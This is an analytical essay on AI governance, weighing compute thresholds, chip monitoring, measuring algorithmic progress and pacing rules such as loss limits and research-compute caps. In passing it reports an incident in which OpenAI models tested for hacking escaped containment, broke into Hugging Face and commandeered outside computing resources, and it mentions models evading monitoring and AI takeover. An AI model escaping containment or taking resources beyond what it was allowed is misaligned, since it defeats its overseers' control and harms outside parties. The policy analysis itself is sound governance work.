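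The gap between the two models is smaller in training compute, the measure that the laws use. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama 7.2 × 10^23. The Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but took only about 5 times less compute, because Meta trained it on more data. Comparing models by size can therefore make compute thresholds look worse than they are, though any legislature is still unlikely to act fast enough to keep up with a fivefold drop in compute within eight months.

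### Training compute is a poor sign of risk on its own

An up-to-date threshold could still pick out the wrong models. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos describe four ways to gain capability without adding as much to total training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and spending more compute when the model answers. They are sympathetic to thresholds and want lawmakers to close these gaps.

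California has partly done so with SB 53, which adds the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to the total. Compute used to generate answers is harder to include, because the developer does not know at the end of training how long users will let the model run on each question. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its predecessor largely by giving much longer answers, and a threshold based on training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

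Differences between companies cause similar errors. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he doesn't have access to their data. If so, a shared compute threshold is laxer for Anthropic, because an Anthropic model just below it would be more capable than a competitor's model trained with the same compute. This is a flattering thing for a company to believe about itself, but it is plausible, because Mertens and colleagues found wide differences in efficiency even within single companies.

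The Hugging Face incident shows that risk can depend heavily on things other than capability. OpenAI had turned off the filters, told the models to hack and left a flaw in their containment. With working filters, or without any route to the internet, the same models would have posed much less danger at the same training compute. A test of hacking skill would have predicted the break-in better than a count of FLOP, but it would not have predicted the flaw that made the break-in possible.

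In his message vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of academic experts, then advised against relying on training compute alone. A few months later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and no test of capability.

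The evidence supports the experts' position. It doesn't support dropping compute as a first screen, because a screen only has to rank models better than the available alternatives do. Within one company and one year, the model trained with the most compute is still often the most capable, and Nesov's guesses about Claude fit that pattern. One alternative is pretraining loss, which a METR employee quoted by thezvi considers a much better guide than compute for pacing AI development. But a rule based on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. A company can also calculate training compute in advance, whereas it learns a model's loss only by training it.

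### Watching chips is a different matter

The LessWrong user backslashN called the Anthropic disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user in the thread added that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

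Both are right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on where the agreement sets its thresholds. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets them very low. The largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take about 200 years at full speed to perform 10^26 FLOP and 20 years to perform 10^25. Training the Claude models that fell below California's threshold would still have required hardware monitored under the treaty.

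Nesov makes a related point about the capabilities that matter most. If the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut that by a factor of three, a model of that quality would still take 10^26 FLOP, which few organisations could afford. Matching the latest version would take more. Both of Nesov's starting figures are guesses.

A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 13,000 H100s at full speed. At about $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price, the chips would cost $400 million. That many chips are hard to hide, but only if inspectors have good records of who owns which chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had installed 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents of AI hardware by the end of 2025, so the run would use only about 0.1% of the world's supply.

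The best argument for monitoring chips comes from the same estimate. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the total, an average of roughly a million H100 equivalents each. A million H100s at full speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours. Companies that can produce frontier models with runs of this size have bought far more hardware than the runs require, because they also need chips to serve customers and to run the experiments that find better methods. McCandlish argues that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs, but still calls compute an important foundation for AI research. An inspector who tracks total holdings can therefore see who is able to do frontier research at scale, even if the final training runs get smaller.

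In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues base their case for compute governance on properties of the hardware. Inspectors can detect large clusters and count chips, governments can deny chips to particular buyers, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. A better training algorithm lets the same number of chips do more, but it changes none of these properties. Reasoning models weaken training thresholds by moving compute from training to use, but they leave the case for monitoring chips largely intact because generating long answers also requires chips.

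Plan A, however, weakens part of the argument about research. If an agreement makes every new method public, a secret project can copy the methods without running the experiments, so it needs far less hardware than the companies that discovered them. Inspectors would then still have to look for individual training runs.

Chip monitoring is also much better at limiting how widely someone can use a model than at stopping a particular misuse. Each copy of a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of an H100's rated speed. Running 700 copies, the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, would take only seven H100s at full speed and perhaps dozens in practice, while a million copies would take at least 10,000. An inspector might notice a deployment of a million copies, but counting chips would not have revealed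 the attack on Hugging Face. According to a California State Assembly committee, the models also commandeered outside computing resources along the way, which a register of OpenAI's own hardware would not have included.

Even for training runs, chip counts give a looser limit on FLOP than they used to. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit number format as in the 16-bit format many developers have used, while for older chips the ratio is about 2. An inspector who knows how many Rubin chips ran and for how long, but not which format they used, can be wrong about the FLOP by a factor of 4.4.

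So the disclosure brings forward the date when monitoring chips and data centres stops working, but it does not show that monitoring them is useless. The table gives the time until 16 H100s, running at full speed for one year, could produce a forbidden capability. The rows differ in how much compute the capability initially requires.

| Compute needed at the start | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
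|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.2 years | 5.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.6 years | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.9 years | 3.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |

A planner who believed Nesov's old figure for the Opus 4 models and now moves down one row loses about a year if g is 3 and about three months if g is 50. The value of g matters much more than the row. If g is 2, a treaty could rely on counting chips for almost six years even in the bottom row, and for longer if small clusters gain less from new methods than large ones do. If g is 50, it could do so for less than two years in any row, which is little more than the time it might take to negotiate the treaty.

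## What would it take to monitor algorithmic progress?

So much depends on g that governments would gain a lot from measuring it instead of guessing. To measure it, an overseer has to count training compute the same way for every model and tell when two models are equally capable. AI companies already have most of the data, but outsiders have only partial compute figures and no measure of capability that works equally well for every company.

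### Counting the same compute each time

The data website Our World in Data has asked AI companies, as a first step, to publish how much compute they used to train each of their models (Ritchie, 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). The companies already know these figures and could release them right away. Other kinds of transparency are easier to postpone, since a company can argue that a public system for reporting security incidents takes time to set up.

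A single compute total for each model would correct a lot of bad guesses, but it would not be enough to measure g, because companies can disagree about what counts as training. Suppose an older model took 10^26 FLOP, nearly all of it for pretraining. A year later, an equally capable model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Then g is 3.3 if the totals cover only pretraining and 1.7 if they cover both stages.

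In reinforcement learning, a model uses compute both to write out attempts at a task, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and to learn from some of those attempts, at about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a model that uses 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens and learns from a quarter of them, the writing takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the learning takes 1.5 × 10^23. An account that covered only the learning would leave out more than half of the compute. The accounts should also include the compute used to write synthetic training text.

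The larger models that developers use as teachers for distillation are harder to account for. Suppose a company trains one teacher with 10^26 FLOP and uses it for ten students. Adding the full amount to each student's total counts the same compute ten times. Dividing it among the students lowers every student's total whenever the company trains another one. Listing the teacher separately, with its name and training compute, is better because a regulator can then include it or leave it out, depending on the rule. A developer that distilled another company's model may not know how much compute that model took, but can still name the model.

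### From loss per token to bits per byte

The capability measure has to keep working for years, and benchmarks usually don't. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lorica observes that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

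The losses that companies publish are averages per token, and each company has its own tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into shorter, more predictable pieces lowers the average loss even if the model predicts the text as a whole no better. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison makes Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit on loss.

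Comparing losses reported by different companies could produce large errors. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own test text. Anyone who treated these losses as if they were on the same scale would wrongly conclude that Anthropic passed Pachocki's threshold more than three years ago.

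Measuring loss per byte removes most of this problem. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a letter of English usually takes one. The conversion is

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

The table applies it to two invented models reading the same passage of 1,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 400 |
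| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Loss for the whole passage | 200 | 200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Model B's loss per token is much lower, but the two models predict the passage equally well. Either could be used to compress it to about 36 bytes. OpenAI employees correctly told Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard.

Agreeing on the text is harder, because some text is more predictable than other text. A fair comparison needs one set of passages that no company has trained on, since a model can recite text from its training data. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make such a shared dataset pretty easily. Keeping it secret would take more care. Companies are unlikely to hand over their models' weights, so the tester would have to run the passages on a company's own computers, where the company could record them. The tester could use new passages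 each time, written after the models' training data was collected. Running some older models on both the old and the new passages would put the results on one scale.

Bits per byte leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, so the overseer also needs to test the finished model and record how many tokens it used to answer. Bits per byte also doesn't show which capabilities a model has. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious objection to using loss as a legal limit, but it matters less for measuring g, which only requires knowing that two models are equally good.

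### Training the old recipe again

Even with good accounts and a good test, comparisons of finished models mix the effects of better methods and larger training runs. To separate these effects, a company can keep the complete recipe for an older model, including its code, data and settings, and train models with the old and new recipes at several levels of compute.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The old recipe is a year older than the new one, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers its result by 0.040 bits per byte. The gain is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one:

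gain = 10^((old − new) / 0.040).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old recipe, bits per byte | New recipe, bits per byte | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.560 | 0.553 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 0.520 | 0.508 | 2.0 |
| 10^24 | 0.480 | 0.463 | 2.7 |
| 10^25 | 0.440 | 0.418 | 3.5 |
| 10^26 | 0.400 (extrapolated) | 0.373 | 4.7 |

Suppose the company's best model last year used the old recipe and 10^25 FLOP, and this year's uses the new recipe and 10^26. This year's model is as good as one that would have taken 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the old recipe, 47 times the compute of last year's model. That factor breaks down as

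47 ≈ 10 × 3.5 × 1.3.

The 10 is the growth in compute. The 3.5 is the gain at last year's scale, which the company would have had without more chips. The 1.3 is the additional gain the new recipe gives because the run is larger.

To know how far a threshold has drifted, a regulator needs to know how much less compute the new recipe takes to match last year's model. Reaching that model's 0.440 bits per byte takes about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe, 3.1 times less than with the old one, so g is 3.1 for that capability. If the company reported its gain of 4.7 and the regulator lowered the threshold by that factor each year, the threshold would be about 3.6 times too low after three such years. A university group limited to 10^22 FLOP gains a factor of 1.5 from the new recipe.

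The experiment is affordable for a leading developer. Training models with both recipes at the three smallest scales takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2% of the compute for this year's model. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, this would cost about $1.6 million. Last year's model already provides the old recipe's result at 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with the new recipe at that scale would cost about $7 million more, and the company could skip it if the results of the smaller runs fit a line closely enough.

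Patel and Han ran a small public version of such monitoring by combining model recipes and datasets from different years. This shows whether gains from a recipe depend on the dataset, and in their tests they mostly did not. Adding the separate effects of recipe and dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Their work also shows two ways to get the design wrong. One is to rely on bits per byte alone when the new recipe includes new data, because a model trained on text resembling the test passages gets a lower loss without being more capable. The overseer should use varied passages and check the bits-per-byte result against task scores. The other is to train the test models on too little text. Patel and Han say that leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and a strict data filter that looks good at 20 tokens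 per parameter may do harm at 2,000.

### Every few months or every few years

Davidson uses made-up figures to describe two ways a company could calculate its own algorithmic progress. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, the better model would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the gain is about 3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of companies becoming 10 times as efficient each year come from calculations like this one. The other way is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

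Davidson prefers the second calculation because the post is about whether AI could rapidly improve itself while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would help settle this question. The table of old and new recipes above would provide the inputs for both calculations and for the regulator's.

How often a company measures its algorithmic progress can greatly affect the rate it finds. Suppose the company in the invented table adopts its improvement and then makes no others for five years, while its training compute grows 5-fold a year from 10^25 FLOP. If it compares its current recipe with the previous one every quarter, it records a gain of about 3.5 once and then nothing, because both recipes in every later comparison include the improvement. An analyst who compares the company's newest model with the original recipe after five years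 will find a gain of 9.7, because compute has grown 3,125-fold and the improvement produces a larger gain in larger runs. Averaged over the five years, the quarterly measurements give 1.3-fold progress a year and the single comparison gives 1.6-fold.

The analyst can avoid this inflation by holding the capability constant instead of following the newest model. Matching the company's original model takes 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in both the first year and the fifth, so the saving stays at 3.1-fold.

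Short intervals also magnify errors, as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 did. A 12% error in a quarterly gain becomes a 57% error in g when annualized. If gw is right that OpenAI released two years of accumulated research in early 2026, a quarterly figure from that spring would have been very unrepresentative. An overseer could measure every quarter but calculate g by multiplying four consecutive quarterly gains. Once a year, it could also compare the newest recipe directly with one from several years earlier to see whether small errors have accumulated.

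### What people have asked companies to publish

Most public requests ask for less than this. After OpenAI published its losses, thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to do the same, and said that numbers comparable only within one company would be fine at first. Anthropic published its losses four days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example. METR's analysis of the loss data, by Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham, discusses what additional data would help interpret it. The most valuable additions for estimating g would be each model's training compute, which Raschka also wanted, and the results of smaller runs with the same recipe.

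METR had asked Anthropic for better evidence before either company published its losses. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended reporting other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. A controlled comparison of recipes would give such warning, since a company can run it before training its next large model.

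### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun already provides one public, controlled measurement of algorithmic progress. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips and the same collection of web text. Each record comes with its code. In an April 2026 analysis listed on its research *Notes* page, METR classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by how fundamental each change was and where the idea came from, and looked for contributions by AI agents.

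The speedrun shows that efficiency can keep improving for a long time. By some measures, training a model of this kind has become 700 times as efficient since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. METR interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers imply that each further 1% improvement takes around 16 hours of work, or about $2,400. The effort per successful contribution seems to have stayed roughly constant, though METR regards part of its evidence for this as very speculative.

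METR also had AI agents attempt the challenge, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. Newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements. Even so, METR estimated that after an agent had spent at most $3,000, any further money would have been better spent on a human. It concluded that agents working alone were not yet having a dramatic effect on progress in the speedrun. Anyone can repeat this test with each new model, so the speedrun could give an early sign that AI is starting to accelerate this kind of research.

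However, the speedrun is a poor measure of g for a legal threshold. Eight H100s at full speed perform about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 86 seconds, which is more than 100 million times below the American thresholds. The competition rewards shorter training times, which a contributor can achieve by making the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations. Because the text is fixed, the speedrun also does not measure gains from better data, which produced the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiments. Some ideas do carry over to larger models, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun and now widely used. But a company with a valuable method has little reason to reveal it in a public contest.

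### No trace, and good reasons to hide

Unlike a data centre, a better algorithm may be just a few lines of code that a researcher can copy or remember, so no inspection can show that a company doesn't have it.

An inspector can still measure an algorithm's effect without reading it. If chip records show how much compute went into a model and a tester measures how capable it is, the inspector can calculate the model's efficiency. But this works only after the company has trained the model and submitted it for testing. Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit on pretraining loss would give companies an incentive to keep finding better methods and leave them unused. Rivals could steal these methods, or the company could use them all at once if it broke the rule or the limit was relaxed. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. An overseer who watched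 only finished models would underestimate g until the accumulated progress appeared all at once. Testing recipes during research would give some warning.

A company could also manipulate the measurements. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it assigns that text zero probability. This trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones. To catch them, auditors would read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once for legitimate reasons. Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a base model is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a company that wanted to sabotage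 its result on a particular dataset could easily do so.

A company's incentive depends on how the measurement will be used. A company facing a limit on loss wants its model to look worse than it is. If a regulator uses g to lower a compute threshold, the company wants its progress to look slow, and it can achieve that by tuning the old recipe carefully and the new one badly. An overseer could check for this by comparing the company's real model with a prediction from small runs. In the invented table, the line through the new recipe's three smallest runs predicts 0.373 bits per byte at 10^26 FLOP. If the real model does much better than that, the company may not have tested the recipe it actually uses. The check isn't conclusive, because a method that helps only in very large runs would produce the same result, so an overseer should treat a large gap as a reason to ask for a test at a larger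 scale.

Honest companies also have a reason for secrecy, since the most informative evidence is useful to competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gave rivals a clearer picture of where the company stands. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how much secrecy can restrict even an outsider with good access. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

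This arrangement lets readers see where evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what it means. A regulator would often need only a single number, such as a yearly gain of 3.1, which reveals far less than the training recipe behind it. The number could still do harm, because competitors who saw that a company's efficiency had risen 10-fold in a quarter would know that a major improvement was possible.

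### Who could hold the data

The European Commission has the strongest legal access. The AI Act, as adopted, requires providers of most general-purpose models to record training compute in their technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act does not require them to retrain models with old recipes for comparison.

American states have less access to the information needed to monitor algorithmic progress. California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no regular access to training recipes or to compute figures for models below the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues say the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. They add that California will need more capacity for evaluation and assessment. Checking a claim about algorithmic efficiency would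 require staff who can tell a well-tuned training run from a poorly tuned one.

Independent evaluators have that expertise and have seen more than any regulator is known to have seen, but only when companies invited them. Larsen and colleagues support common limits on loss if a reasonable third party judges whether companies keep to them, and note that Pachocki's proposal does not say who would judge. An evaluator could do the same job for g by running the comparison on the company's own machines, leaving the recipes there and giving the regulator only the gains and their margins of error. The company could end the arrangement at any time unless a law or contract prevented it.

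### How precise the estimate has to be

If a regulator's estimate of g is wrong by a factor of e, a threshold that moves at the estimated rate will be wrong by a factor of e^t after t years. To keep the threshold within a factor k of the right place until the next correction, the estimate of g has to be within a factor of

e = k^(1/t).

| Time until the next correction | Largest error in g that keeps the line within 3-fold | Within 10-fold |
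|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 years | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 5 years | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |

Ho's range of 2 to 50, around a best guess of 10, means the estimate could be off by up to 5-fold in either direction. That is accurate enough for a regulator who corrects the threshold every year and can tolerate a 10-fold miss, provided each correction starts from a fresh measurement of how much compute the capability takes. It isn't accurate enough if a yearly report has to go through a legislature, making the whole cycle two years long. A treaty with a fixed five-year schedule would need an estimate within 1.6-fold, and no published estimate comes close.

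A controlled experiment comparing two training recipes could measure algorithmic progress. With the invented numbers in the table, an error of 0.002 in the difference between the recipes changes the estimated gain by only 12%. But the experiment measures progress over the past year, so a policy schedule based on it would still become inaccurate if AI later sped up algorithmic research.

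## Which rules could work while the rate stays uncertain?

A legislature that wants to act in 2027 can't wait for a good measurement of g, but it can compare how each rule would do if g turned out to be 3 or 30. Both values lie well inside Ho's range. In the network-intrusion example, the capability needs 10^26 FLOP at first. Suppose that nobody has yet done a larger run than the one that produced it. Two years later the same capability needs 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 3 and 1.1 × 10^23 if g is 30. With chips improving as before, the run then costs about $3.5 million if g is 3 and $35,000 if g is 30.

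### Lower, scheduled and relative thresholds

The easiest change is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, the same as the EU's threshold. Fast algorithmic progress would soon offset this tenfold reduction, though. In the six months since June, the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen 1.7-fold if g is 3 and 5.5-fold if g is 30.

The table compares Anthropic's threshold with the current US threshold and with two that adjust automatically. For each, it gives the time until a developer could train a model with the example capability while staying below the threshold.

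| Threshold | Where it stands after 3 years | Time until it misses the capability, g = 3 | Same, g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | None | None |
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
| 10^25 FLOP, falling tenfold a year | 10^22 | Never | 2.1 years |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 1.25 × 10^27 | 10 months | 5.5 months |

The last row assumes that the largest runs keep growing 5-fold a year.

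A schedule in the statute does best on this test, but it can set the threshold far too low. If g is 3, the threshold after three years will be 370 times lower than it needs to be. A training run at that threshold would cost about $2,000, so the law would cover students. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic's version does, would protect the students if g is 3. But if g is 30, it would also exempt a small developer that builds a dangerous model for $35,000.

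A legislature could make the schedule much safer by having an agency measure once a year how much compute the capability currently requires and restart the schedule from there. A schedule that assumed a rate of 10 would then be off by only about threefold before the next correction, whether g is 3 or 30. The measurement would be hard to get because it depends on data that only the companies have.

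A relative threshold covers runs within some factor of the largest run to date, so it rises as the largest runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 models a year, which one regulator could examine. That number doesn't depend directly on g. However, a relative threshold stops covering models with a given capability sooner than a fixed threshold that starts at the same level. This may be acceptable for a filter, since the regulator has already examined the first model with that capability and can warn defenders. A relative threshold makes no sense as a cap, because the limit would loosen every year.

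In practice, one company can also raise the threshold for everyone. If it trains a model with more than ten times as much compute as anyone else, the rule no longer covers any of its rivals. A regulator could avoid this by basing the threshold on the median of the five biggest developers' largest runs. That wouldn't help with a company that gets frontier results from far smaller runs than its rivals, which is roughly what McCandlish believes about Anthropic.

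### Covering the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate developers instead of individual models. Such a law might cover every company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. The company's duties would extend to all its powerful models, including those it uses only internally, however little compute each one took to train. Nobody would have to determine which Claude models were above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 has a similar company-level test, $500 million in revenue, but it applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

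Research spending is probably a better test than revenue. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything, so a revenue test would miss it. Spending also appears in accounts that auditors already check. A firm could try to move research into affiliates or relabel it as product development. A spending test could address the first tactic by including affiliates' research spending, much as SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue.

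This design covers the leading companies at either rate, since they spend heavily on research whether g is 3 or 30. It does not cover developers that spend less than the threshold. A developer with $100 million can pay for the example run today and stay far below that threshold. One with $1 million will be able to pay for it in 2.8 years if g is 3 and in 13 months if g is 30.

Defenders of company-based rules can answer that the regulator will usually have seen the capability in a large developer's model by then. That gives almost three years' notice if g is 3, but only about one if g is 30. After that, the rules don't cover the small developers who cause the concern. A statute could narrow the gap by covering developers that meet either the spending test or the compute test, instead of only those that meet both. It would then cover large spenders whatever they train, and small ones when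 they do a very large training run.

### Testing what the model can do

A rule that bases duties on tested capability does not depend on g. A model that passes a hacking test triggers the duties whether it took 10^26 or 10^23 FLOP to train. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, and thezvi complained in late November that the company had not named a concrete metric. Four days later, Kaplan named three things to track alongside loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026): the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

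The main weakness is timing, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Testing can also be dangerous. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking skill, so a duty to contain a model has to begin before the test that shows containment is needed. California's November recommendations address part of this problem. The Governor describes independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, which could catch a capability as it emerges.

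It's also unclear who would have to test. After two years, few developers can afford the example run if g is 3, but anyone with $35,000 can if g is 30, and a state can't make all of them hire professional evaluators. A public laboratory could test released models, but not those that developers keep secret. Running a small reasoning model through ten benchmarks cost Scher $38, which suggests that a first screen would be cheap, even if serious hacking tests cost far more.

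In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest regulating risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The researchers consider this the ideal system if a government can run it well, but admit that such subjective estimates leave room for incompetence or malice. The 1% limit is only an example, and a high one, since it would allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

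### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pacing rules limit how fast the leading companies advance, rather than setting which models are subject to duties. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Pachocki proposed a pacing rule in November, along with OpenAI's loss data. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

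A loss limit depends on how well training worked rather than how much compute it used. A company reaches the limit sooner if g is 30 than if g is 3, but it can't avoid the limit by training more efficiently. The limit therefore doesn't need to change as algorithms improve, although it is hard to apply across companies because they use different tokenizers.

The value of g does affect what happens when the limit lifts. Researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime, and Lorica lists this among the problems that Anthropic's response raised. After a one-year wait, a company could use its compute 3 times as efficiently if g is 3 and 30 times as efficiently if g is 30. If each tenfold gain in effective compute lowers loss by 0.05, the company's next run would lower its loss by 0.024 in the first case and 0.074 in the second, without any more chips. For comparison, the loss of OpenAI's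 unreleased November model is 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so, as 凤凰网 explains, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also easily make their losses look worse by changing how they train a model, without making it any weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will stop behaving as their developers intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, and says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

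The AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, is more favorable to the idea. Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit leaves a large gap, because they think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter models despite the limit. They argue that this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, unless it displaces better rules. They also think waiting is worthwhile despite the backlog of unused methods, unless the later rush to use them does more damage than the extra time prevents. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves some backlog. For instance, a cap on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back to research.

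Their reply deals well with Kaplan's complaint that the limit is partial, though they published two days before Kaplan did. It doesn't deal with the worry about reinforcement learning, which is that the limit could make the work that continues more dangerous. They would favor a loss limit much more if it came with restrictions on the buildup of unused algorithmic progress.

Recent history also gives a reason not to tie a rule to one stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws around ever-larger pretraining runs just as that approach seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning. Less than two years later, OpenAI's pretraining losses were falling faster than ever. A law written around either stage would have been out of date for part of that time.

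### Capping the compute that goes into research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that acts more directly on algorithmic progress. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours and details such as the user, model and data. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to identify the work that improves capabilities. An independent auditor would verify the totals before the company published them. In an example disclosure, the company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities.

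Governments or the companies could then limit the capabilities share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S.

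The capabilities share includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and the AI agents that help with any of these. This work produces better training methods, so the cap would lower g without requiring anyone to predict it. If the cap halved the speed of algorithmic progress, a g of 3 would become 1.7 and a g of 30 would become 5.5. A fixed threshold would then become ten times too high in 4.2 years instead of 2.1 if g started at 3, and in 16 months instead of 8 if g started at 30.

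Nobody knows whether a 15% cap would have that much effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow new algorithms, and going from 64% to 15% would cut research compute just over fourfold. Because the cap limits a share of compute rather than an amount, a company whose total compute tripled every year would have as much research compute as before after about 16 months. To keep research compute below its old level for longer, the cap would have to keep falling.

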